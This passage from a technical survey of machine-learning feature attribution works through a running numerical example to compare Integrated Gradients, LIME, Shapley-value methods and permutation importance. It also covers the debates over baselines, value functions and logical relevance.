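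A route that doubles back can produce absurd scores while satisfying all four axioms. Suppose it goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 3), (0, 3) and back to (0, 0), then through (1, 0) to (1, 3). Along this route x1 gains 2, loses 11 and gains 2 again, so it scores −7, and x2 scores 18. The scores still add up to 11, but x1's score is negative even though raising x1 never lowers the output in this region. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such cases with an extra axiom: if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input, no score may be negative. In the running example, this restricts s to between 0 and 9. The methods that satisfy all five axioms are averages over routes that never double back, including the Shapley value, which averages over all orders of moving one feature at a time.

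The symmetry axiom does not single out the straight line either, because a method can follow that line whenever the axiom applies and take another route otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, also require that scores stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Integrated Gradients is then the only method that meets both requirements among those that follow a single route without doubling back.

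They also characterise it by how it divides products. When the baseline is zero, it divides a product in proportion to the exponents, so in the running example x1 gets 3 of the 9 points from x1·x2² and x2 gets 6. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find this fairer than an equal split, but doubt that any single method is best for every purpose. Their proofs are most useful for making the choice explicit, because someone who thinks credit shouldn't depend on exponents has a reason to use another method.

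Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity from the axioms above and add a continuity condition. They first choose scores for simple functions that equal 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside it. Since combinations of these functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, these choices determine the scores for the whole model. Each score is then a weighted integral of the model's output, and choosing a method amounts to choosing the weights.

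In their introductory example, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary evenly over their ranges. If x1 ranges from 0 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 3, the running example gives x1 a score of 5 and x2 a score of 5.5. These scores need no baseline, but they are average outputs, not shares of a difference. A third feature that the function ignored would score 2.5, the overall average output, so without sensitivity (b) a positive score doesn't show that the model uses a feature.

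### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of method. These are the Integrated Gradients scores for the running example with three baselines:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Difference to explain | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

With (0, 3) as the baseline, the difference is still 11, but x2's score falls from 6 to 0 because x2 is already 3 at the baseline and does not change. Checking that the baseline's output is close to zero would not reveal this effect, because the output is 0 at both (0, 0) and (0, 3).

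A black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution, even in a photograph of a blackbird, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out. Sundararajan and colleagues chose black because it gives a near-zero output and contains no objects. They wanted both properties because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph so that the network's score for "elephant" became zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attribution would partly reflect the alteration. For text, they replaced the numbers that represent each word with zeros. No real word has this representation, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words numbers close to zero.

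The average input is another common baseline. Sarpong and Commey note that for photographs this is a uniform grey image, so grey pixels get no credit. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that the average state of a physical system may be one the system never reaches. For photographs, the baseline can also be a blurred copy of the image, which keeps the broad areas of colour but loses the detail. Credit then goes mainly to edges and textures, and almost none goes to the middle of a plain blue sky.

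*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measures how much the choice of baseline matters for 500 photographs and one classifier. Its measure, DiffID, is higher when restoring a map's top-ranked pixels raises the class score quickly and deleting them lowers it quickly. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average one and 0.304 with a blurred one. A variant that follows a different path, adding coarse structure before fine detail, varied only between 0.314 and 0.345. These results show that a comparison between methods can depend on the baseline, which many users leave at its default, though they don't show that blurring is right for every question.

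An analyst can average the scores over many baselines instead of relying on one. Expected Gradients, as *FRInGe* (2026) describes it, does this with baselines usually drawn from the data. Completeness still holds in a modified form, because the averaged scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. With baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0), the average scores in the running example are 2.5 and 7.5. Their sum is 10, which equals the output of 11 minus the average baseline output of 1. Averaging makes the scores less dependent on any one baseline, but the analyst must still choose which group to draw baselines from, as the lender had to choose between all applicants and only approved ones.

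Critics see the scores' dependence on a baseline as a weakness. Defenders reply that the question "why this output?" is incomplete without "rather than what?" *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* counts an explicit baseline as an advantage because it specifies the question being answered, and Sarpong and Commey treat scores from different baselines as answers to different questions. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA, they compared a sequence with the typical frequencies of its four letters, or with shuffled copies of itself.

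The reply is convincing when somebody cares about the contrast. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses tissue from tumour-free slides as the baseline to explain why a classifier detects a tumour in a microscope slide. A pathologist can understand that comparison and would probably have asked for it. Few pathologists would ask how a slide differs from a black image, so a black baseline needs a separate argument that black represents missing information.

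## LIME and Shapley values

Integrated Gradients moves all the features together from the baseline to the input. LIME and Shapley-based methods instead switch whole features off and on in many combinations and record the model's output each time. They don't need derivatives or the model's parameters, so they also work on decision trees and on models that an analyst can only query.

In the running example, f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2² at (1, 3), let switching a feature off mean setting it to 0. There are four combinations:

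| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 11 |
| x1 only | 2 |
| x2 only | 0 |
| Neither | 0 |

LIME and the Shapley value both start from these four outputs and differ in how they combine them.

### LIME

LIME is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted explanations in terms that a person can recognise, whatever the model works with internally. For text they used the presence or absence of each word. For images they used "superpixels", which are connected patches of similar pixels. The method has five steps:

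1. Make many altered copies of the input by removing random words or turning random superpixels grey.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear model g(z) = c + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where zᵢ is 1 if piece i is present and 0 if not. The best fit has the smallest weighted sum of squared errors.
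5. Report the coefficients w₁, w₂ and so on as the scores. To keep the list short, select a limited number of pieces before the final fit. Ribeiro and colleagues used ten for images.

In the running example, let D² be the number of removed features, and choose σ so that each removal halves the weight. The best linear model is then −4 + 8·z1 + 6·z2:

| Features present | Weight | Output of f | Output of the linear model |
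|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| x1 only | ½ | 2 | 4 |
| x2 only | ½ | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | ¼ | 0 | −4 |

LIME therefore gives x1 a score of 8 and x2 a score of 6. No linear model can match all four outputs, because x1 and x2 interact. LIME's linear model is off by 1 even for the input it is meant to explain, and the scores add up to 14 instead of 11.

The scores also depend on the width of the neighbourhood. If each removal multiplies the weight by r, x1 scores 2 + 9/(1 + r) and x2 scores 9/(1 + r):

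| r | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| ½ | 8 | 6 |
| ¼ | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 11 | Close to 9 |

As the neighbourhood shrinks, the scores approach the occlusion scores, 11 and 9, rather than the gradients, 11 and 6. LIME never makes a small change to x2. Even the copies nearest the input are missing a whole feature, so "local" here means that most features are present.

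When an input has many pieces, there are too many combinations to try, so LIME tries a random sample of them, and two runs on the same input can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because of the weights, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Larger samples reduce the noise but take longer. In 2016, using 5,000 samples to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest took under 3 seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of a large image classifier took about 10 minutes.

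Rough scores can still reveal a faulty model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen messages. For one message, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the message headers, which the accuracy figure did not show.

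Ribeiro and colleagues also described where LIME fails. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no list of superpixels can explain the label, because the colour belongs to the whole picture. If the model is strongly nonlinear even near the input, no linear model will fit it well. The analyst can at least detect poor fit by comparing the linear model's outputs with the original model's on the altered copies, as in the first table above.

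### The Shapley value

LIME leaves the weights to the analyst. The Shapley value removes that choice by starting from requirements that a fair division should meet. In Shapley's original setting, players cooperate in a game and share the winnings. Here the players are M features, and a value function v gives the value of the game for every group S of features that are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

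φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in the group. The last bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore averages a feature's added effect over all the orders in which the features could arrive. The running example has two orders:

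| Order of arrival | x1 adds | x2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 2 | 9 |
| x2, then x1 | 11 | 0 |
| Average | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The scores add up to 11. Shapley values split the 9 points from the interaction equally between x1 and x2, whereas Integrated Gradients gave 6 of them to x2 because x2 is squared. The exponent does not affect this equal split, because the Shapley calculation uses only the outputs with x2 at 0 and at 3.

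Shapley proved that this is the only division with four properties. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists them, though it argues against using Shapley values to measure feature importance. The properties correspond to four of the axioms behind Integrated Gradients (completeness, symmetry, sensitivity (b) and linearity), but they concern the value function v instead of the model f. Game theorists call the third property "dummy" (a feature that adds nothing to any group scores zero) and the fourth "additivity".

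Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different list of requirements. The main one, consistency, is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every group. They prove that any other way of giving one score per feature either breaks consistency or gives scores that don't add up to the output, as LIME did above.

### KernelSHAP

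Twenty features form more than a million groups, so computing the exact value is often impractical. Lundberg and Lee found that a regression like LIME's returns the Shapley values if the weights are chosen correctly. A group with s of the M features present must have the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of groups of that size. The weight is infinite for the full group and the empty group, so the linear model must match those two outputs exactly. In the running example, this fixes c at 0 and requires w₁ + w₂ = 11. The two remaining outputs, 2 and 0, have equal weights. The best fit therefore overshoots both by the same amount, 4.5, which gives scores of 6.5 and 4.5.

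With four features, groups of one or three have a weight of ¼ and groups of two have a weight of ⅛. LIME's weights fall as more features are removed, but the Shapley weights are highest for the smallest and largest groups, because the Shapley value includes what a feature adds to a nearly empty group as well as to a nearly full one. In the earlier example, equal weights also gave 6.5 and 4.5, but only because there were two features. For the product x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), equal weights give each feature ¼ and the Shapley weights give each ⅓.

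KernelSHAP runs this regression on a sample of the groups. Lundberg and Lee report that it needs fewer runs of the model than estimating each feature's Shapley value separately. Its results are still estimates, and how meaningful they are depends on the value function.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

Few models accept an input with a feature missing, so the analyst has to decide what the model should output when only some features count as present. The formula for the Shapley value does not settle this. Three value functions are common:

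| Value function | v(S) | What happens to an absent feature |
|---|---|---|
| Single-reference | f(x_S, x′) | It takes its value from one baseline x′ |
| Interventional (or marginal) | Average of f(x_S, X) | It takes values from the data, whatever the present features are |
| Conditional (or observational) | Average of f(X) given X_S = x_S | It takes the values it tends to have when the present features have theirs |

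In these formulas, x_S denotes the actual values of the present features, and X denotes a random case from the data. Another option is to train a new model for every group of features. This avoids filling in values, but it requires a great deal of computation, and the scores then describe a collection of models.

The running example used a single baseline, (0, 0). *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that interventional scores are an average of single-baseline scores over many baselines. With the baseline (1, 0), x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 9. If the data consisted of only (0, 0) and (1, 0), the interventional scores would be 3.25 for x1 and 6.75 for x2.

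Conditional scores can be very different. Take the model f = x1, which ignores x2 completely. Suppose x1 and x2 both follow the standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. At the point (1, 1) the values are:

| Features present | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 0.8 |
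| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

The third row differs because x1 averages 0.8 in the data when x2 is 1, so knowing that x2 is 1 raises the expected output to 0.8 even though the model never uses x2. The conditional score of x2 is 0.4, the average of the 0.8 it adds when it comes first and the 0 it adds when it comes second. The conditional score of x1 is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. The interventional scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

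The 0.4 is consistent with the dummy axiom, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The axiom is about v, and in the conditional game x2 adds something to the empty group. But someone reading the scores cares whether f depends on x2. Shapley's theorem guarantees a unique division of v, but v may still describe the model poorly.

### True to the model or true to the data

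Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function. Because it is hard to compute, they approximated it by treating the features as independent, which amounts to using the interventional value function. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that this was a mistake because the interventional function is the right one to use.

One argument for the interventional value function rests on the distinction between a person's real characteristics and the numbers entered into a program. A person's income may affect their debt, or a third factor may affect both, but each input to the program affects the output directly, and an analyst can set one without changing the others. To test an input's effect on the output, the analyst sets it to its actual value and lets the absent inputs vary as they usually do. The interventional value function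 is defined this way, so it requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also object to giving scores to features that a model never uses. They argue that citing the Shapley value's uniqueness is meaningless because its many versions give such different results. They recommend the single-reference version, which they call Baseline Shapley, and give a separate proof of its uniqueness.

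Janzing and colleagues disagree with Sundararajan and Najmi about symmetry. Suppose f = x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and each is either 1 or 2. If x1 is 2 in 50% of cases and x2 is 2 in 90%, then at (2, 2) x1 scores 0.5 and x2 scores 0.1, although the model adds them in the same way. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the less common value should get more of the difference from the average. Their reply seems right if the average is the chosen comparison, which is also why the lender's applicant with exactly average debt got no score for debt.

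Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right value function depends on the question. In their view, interventional scores suit questions about a particular model, and conditional scores suit questions about the world that the data describe. They support this with two experiments.

For the first, they trained a model on loans from the lender LendingClub to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by score and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because for a linear model, a feature's interventional score is exactly how much the output changes when that feature is set to its average. The experiment shows how much the choice of score matters on real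 data, but the conditional scores could hardly have done better in it.

The other experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 randomly chosen genes, plus noise. They then trained a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. They ranked the genes by the average size of their scores over many patients, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. A biologist looking for genes to test in the laboratory would not want to miss one because the model used a correlated gene instead. Chen and colleagues also suggest an alternative remedy, which is to train a model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes and then use interventional scores.

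Chen and colleagues also show how a conditional score can expose a hidden dependence. They left body mass index out of a model that predicted deaths among 25,535 people, but it still received conditional scores because it was correlated with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. If a lender removes a sensitive characteristic but keeps close substitutes for it, conditional scores can reveal the link, although Chen and colleagues concede that an ordinary analysis of correlations could too. A suppressor, which only helps the model remove noise from another feature, can also receive a conditional score even if it is not informative on its own.

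*InstaSHAP* (2025) favours conditional scores because the alternatives give too much weight to the model's algebra and too little to the statistical structure of the data, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional scores as standard. But Chen and colleagues think that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. That seems the better default, because people usually read a score as a fact about the model. Anyone who read the 0.4 above that way would wrongly conclude that the model uses x2.

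*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another option, in which setting a feature also changes whatever that feature causes. In the model f = x1, suppose x2 causes x1. Setting x2 to 1 then raises the expected x1 to 0.8, and the scores are 0.6 for x1 and 0.4 for x2. If x1 causes x2 instead, setting x2 does not change x1, and the scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. The data are the same in both cases, so the analyst needs another source for the direction of causation.

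### Duplicate features and impossible inputs

Kumar and colleagues argue that each value function has a serious defect. Conditional scores require a separate model of how every group of features relates to the rest. They also depend on which features the analyst chooses to list.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if two features, x1 and x2, are both "yes" and 0 otherwise, and each feature is independently "yes" in half of all cases. When both are "yes", each scores 0.375. If the analyst adds an exact copy of x2 to the list, the predictions stay the same, but the conditional score of x1 rises to 0.417. x2 and its copy get 0.167 each, and their total of 0.333 is less than x2 scored alone. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore produce different scores, depending on whether the auditors listed a sensitive feature along with a close substitute.

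One proposed remedy drops the symmetry requirement and averages only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. A copy caused by the original feature then scores zero. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores would depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about causes.

Interventional scores don't require modelling the data, but they do require running the model on inputs that could never occur. Suppose x3 is always the product of x1 and x2. If x1 is 2 and x2 is 3, then x3 must be 6, yet the method also runs the model with 2, 3 and values of x3 taken from other cases. Training never constrained the model's outputs on such inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others in which a model discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but gave innocuous outputs on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the scores made the model look fair.

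Chen and colleagues argue that these are not fatal flaws in the Shapley value, since each version is meaningful when it fits the purpose. This answers the objection that the method has no single meaning, but impossible inputs remain a practical problem for interventional scores, even when those scores are the right choice.

*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) defines feature attribution as giving each feature a score for its influence on the prediction, using only an unmodified dataset from the distribution that the model was trained on. LIME does not meet this definition because it invents altered copies of the input, and the usual SHAP software does not because it combines values from different cases. Training a new model for every group of features would meet the definition, but Li and Ting consider the computation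 infeasible.

DFAX scores a feature by comparing how common its value is among cases that the model puts in the same class as the case being explained with how common it is among all other cases. Suppose an approved applicant owns a home, as do 70% of the applicants the model approves and 40% of those it refuses. Home ownership then scores 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. For a continuous feature such as income, DFAX compares estimated densities instead of percentages. It needs only the dataset and the model's predictions for it, so it doesn't have to query the model again.

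This avoids impossible inputs, but DFAX evaluates each feature on its own. For example, a classifier might answer "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on, with each switch independently on half the time. Each switch is on equally often in both classes, so both score 0, although the answer depends only on them. At a point where the answer is "yes", interventional Shapley values give each switch ¼. DFAX can also give a high score to a feature that the model ignores if it is correlated with one that the model uses. Li and Ting acknowledge that LIME and the usual SHAP methods are meant to do something different, namely describe the model over the whole space of inputs, though they think this aim has few practical applications. Their definition determines which methods suit their question, but it does not show that the other question is a mistake.

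Kumar and colleagues raise another objection, which applies even when the features are independent and the value functions agree. If a model multiplies its features and each feature has an average of zero, the features all get the same Shapley value, whatever their own values are. For x1·x2 at (1, 100), each feature scores 50. They conclude that the scores are uninformative here, and they trace the problem to the additivity axiom, which game theorists have called mathematically convenient. An equal split is defensible, since the output would be 0 if either feature were at its average, but it would mislead someone who expected the larger number to score higher.

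### Features that are irrelevant in a logical sense

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) criticizes Shapley values by comparing them with a strict logical standard of relevance. A set of features is an "abductive explanation" if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and no feature can be dropped from the set without losing the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

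Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, give a model with two features that shows the conflict:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1) the output is 1. Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees this output, so in the logical sense x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 when no feature is known, 1 when x1 is known and 1.25 when x2 is known. Learning x1 first raises the average by 0.25 and learning it second lowers it by 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0. Learning x2 first raises the average by 0.5 and learning it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The irrelevant feature is therefore assigned the entire difference between the output and the average. Interventional and conditional scores are the same here because the features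 are independent, so choosing between them does not help. Létoffé and colleagues construct a similar case for single-reference scores.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) examined two published decision trees and found an irrelevant feature with a larger score than a relevant one in 19.7% of cases for one tree and 16.8% for the other. For diagrams they built from five public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. The conflict is therefore common in small models, but the figures don't measure how often practitioners would meet it. For the two trees, the cases are all the possible combinations of feature values (768 and 486), and the calculation treats each combination as equally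 likely, however rare it may be in practice.

One case from the medical tree illustrates the conflict. The patient's age, which is over five, guarantees the prediction when combined with either living in a rural area or the absence of vomiting. The absence of petechiae, small spots caused by bleeding under the skin, is irrelevant by the logical standard, which concerns what the facts guarantee together. Yet its score is −0.143, while the absence of vomiting scores 0.045. The negative score is correct as an average, because learning that there are no petechiae lowers the expected output when the other facts are not yet known.

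A defender can therefore reply that the Shapley value and logical relevance measure different things, and that neither refutes the other. Huang and Marques-Silva report this objection and reject it. They find it hard to see what a score could mean if it is zero for a feature that alone determines the prediction. They add that changing the prediction by altering as few features as possible never requires altering an irrelevant one. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction scores zero, and consider it disproved.

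The defender's reply is right about the mathematics. In the table above, x2 does affect the model when x1 is 0, so it is not a dummy feature, and x1 scores zero because two real effects cancel out. But the critics are right that a common reading of a zero score, "this feature made no difference to this prediction", is sometimes completely wrong. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) warns that in high-risk uses such readings will lead people to overlook important features.

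### Corrected SHAP scores

By 2025 the critics had stopped blaming the Shapley formula itself. Létoffé and colleagues now locate the fault in the value function, and they propose a replacement:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

For numerical outputs, the analyst sets a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same. Applying the Shapley formula to this value function gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0 in the table above. The model f = x1 also gets scores of 1 and 0, regardless of correlation. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

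The correction discards other information. The scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counted against a prediction. They always add up to 1, so they do not show how far the output is from its average. In the running example, neither feature alone guarantees an output of 11, so each scores ½. All the features tie in any model where every feature can push the output beyond the tolerance, because only the full set gives a guarantee. If the tolerance were small, the lender's linear model would give income and debt ½ each for every applicant. Corrected scores are therefore better suited to classifiers, where many changes leave the predicted class the same.

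The corrected scores are also hard to compute. For some kinds of classifier, fast exact algorithms exist for ordinary SHAP scores, but computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, which means that no fast exact algorithm is known. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also tried a change that needs less computation. They replaced the model with a function that outputs 1 if the model's prediction matches the one being explained and 0 otherwise, then ran the ordinary SHAP software on that function. On six small decision trees with 16 or 24 possible inputs each, the original software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one between 4 and 15 times per tree. The modified version never did, though this isn't guaranteed for other models.

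For larger models, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) describe a tool called nuSHAP in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. It checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs, then estimates the corrected scores. This makes the calculation practical, but the guarantee may fail for inputs outside the sample. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. Average agreement was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 for one on adults' incomes and 0 for images of handwritten digits. They summarise this as essentially no correlation, which fits the digits but not the flowers. Low agreement also doesn't show which ranking is better, because the two tools measure different things.

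Some researchers defend SHAP on its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a recent paper that acknowledges the limitations but points to discoveries in science, engineering and business, and to more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. Their counterexamples cast more doubt on some of those conclusions than on others. If a researcher used SHAP to find a promising gene and then confirmed its effect in the laboratory, the finding does not depend on the score being right. But a bank is relying on the score if it tells an applicant that her debt played no part in its decision because debt scored zero.

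## Permutation importance and other scores for a whole model

A hospital deciding which measurements to keep collecting needs to know how much a model's accuracy depends on each feature across all its patients. Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced with random forests, measures this by shuffling one feature at a time:

importance of feature j = error after shuffling feature j − error before

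The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the trained model's error on test data, meaning cases outside its training data.
2. Take the column of values for feature j and hand them out again to the cases at random. Leave the other features and the true outcomes in place.
3. Run the same model on the altered table and subtract the original error from the new one.
4. Repeat with fresh shuffles and average the results, as *xplainfi* (2026) recommends, because a single shuffle can be lucky or unlucky.

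Shuffling keeps the feature's overall spread of values but breaks its link to the outcome and to the other features.

Suppose the correct answer is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, a rule called exclusive-or. Each bit is 1 half the time, independently of the other, and the classifier applies the rule perfectly. Shuffling the first bit leaves its value unchanged in about half the cases. The classifier is right on those and wrong on the rest, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Shuffling the second bit has the same effect. The two scores add up to 100 percentage points, although the classifier is only 50 points better than guessing. Like occlusion, permutation importance counts a shared effect once for each feature involved, so the scores don't divide up the model's accuracy.

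For a perfect linear model with coefficient w on feature x, the usual error measure is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Shuffling replaces x with a value x′ from a random case, which moves the prediction by w·(x′ − x). The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw, so the average squared error rises from 0 to

2·w²·Var(x)

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove a matching formula for linear models fitted to noisy data, when the score is computed on the data used for fitting. Suppose the lender's formula, 3·income − 2·debt, predicted outcomes exactly, and income had a variance of 1 and debt a variance of 4. Income would then score 2·9·1 = 18 and debt 2·4·4 = 32. Rousseeuw's global scores, the standard deviations of the contributions, would be 3 and 4. Each permutation score is twice the square of Rousseeuw's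 score, so both methods rank the features in the same order.

### Impurity scores and retraining

Training a tree-based model also produces another importance score. The training algorithm for a decision tree splits the cases repeatedly, for example at an income of $30,000, and chooses each split to make the resulting groups less mixed. A common measure of mixture is the Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. It is 0.5 for an even mix of two classes and 0 for a group with only one class. A feature's impurity importance is the total reduction in impurity from all the splits that use it, weighted by the number of cases at each split and averaged over the trees.

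Hooker and Mentch note that impurity-based importance can favour features with many possible split points, as Strobl and others had shown in 2007. Consider four borrowers, two of whom default. Each has a random serial number, and two are labelled A and two B, also at random, so neither feature predicts default. The label allows only one split, while the serial number allows three, and the tree takes the best of them. Averaged over all possible arrangements, the best split reduces impurity by 0.28 for the serial number and 0.17 for the label. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), which uses both impurity-based and permutation importance, considers permutation importance on held-out data more reliable because it measures actual predictive performance.

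An analyst can also delete a feature, train a new model without it and compare the two models' errors. For exclusive-or, this gives the same 50 points, since a model with only one of the bits can only guess. For the perfect linear model with independent features, it gives w²·Var(x), half the permutation score, because the new model in effect uses the feature's average, whereas permutation gives the original model a wrong value.

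When features overlap, the two methods can give completely different scores. If a table lists height in both centimetres and inches, deleting either column doesn't worsen the retrained model's predictions, so both columns score 0 however much height matters. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that retraining compares two models and so doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature. They call the result "algorithm reliance". Retraining also takes an extra training run for every feature.

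### Impossible cases

Like interventional Shapley values, permutation importance can run the model on impossible inputs. In Hooker and Mentch's example, shuffling a pregnancy column while leaving sex in place produces pregnant men. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) mentions retired children and people who finished school before they were born. The score then partly reflects how the model extrapolates, or predicts far from its training data.

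Hooker and Mentch measured the effect in simulations where they knew the correct ranking. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 all had a coefficient of 1, and feature 9 had a coefficient of 1.2. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for linear models, random forests and neural networks. When Hooker and Mentch gave features 1 and 2 a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked those two above features 3, 4 and 5, and often above feature 9. The ranking for linear models was still correct, because a linear model that is right on realistic cases stays right on impossible ones. The distortion thus needs both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination that Hooker and Mentch call very common.

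In a smaller simulation that shows the mechanism, the outcome depended only on x1, but x2 was strongly correlated with x1, so the training data lay along a diagonal. No case had a high x1 and a low x2. A tree's prediction for that empty corner comes from whichever cases share its final group, and these may have either a high x1 or a low x2. The forest's output therefore depended on x2 in the empty corners, and shuffling x2 moved many cases into them. Neural networks failed differently, because their predictions in the empty corners varied widely between training runs.

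The score still correctly measures how the trained model performs on the shuffled table. That could interest an engineer worried about a broken sensor, which can produce impossible combinations of values. But the score is a poor guide to how much the model depends on the feature in ordinary cases.

### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation avoids most impossible cases by swapping a feature's values only between cases that have similar values for the other features. Strobl and others proposed a version for random forests in 2008. According to *Interpretable Models via Pairwise permutations algorithm* (2021), they wanted to correct the inflated scores of correlated features, which forests tend to choose for early splits.

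Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts promotions from age and accumulated wealth. Older people tend to be wealthier, so wealth partly indicates age. Shuffling wealth among people of the same age shows how much the model relies on information in wealth that age does not provide.

For a linear model, conditional permutation replaces the variance in the formula with the variance that remains once the other features are known. Take the model f = x1 from the discussion of Shapley values, where x1 and x2 have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and suppose that it predicts perfectly. Ordinary permutation gives x1 a score of 2. Given x2, the variance of x1 is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so conditional permutation gives x1 a score of 0.72. Both methods give x2 a score of 0. Unlike conditional Shapley values, conditional permutation never gives a nonzero score to a feature that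 the model ignores, because the other features keep their values.

Exact matches are rare when there are many features or some are continuous. Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting the feature from the others and shuffling only the prediction errors. Suppose people aged 30 have an average wealth of $50,000 and people aged 60 an average of $300,000. A 30-year-old with $60,000 is $10,000 above average, so a 60-year-old who receives that error is assigned a wealth of $310,000. This works if the errors have the same distribution at every age, which is doubtful for wealth. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* proposes other ways to restrict the shuffling, and proves that one kind of method reproduces the original distribution of the data if the features fit a particular statistical model. Every version requires a second model that describes how the features relate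 to one another.

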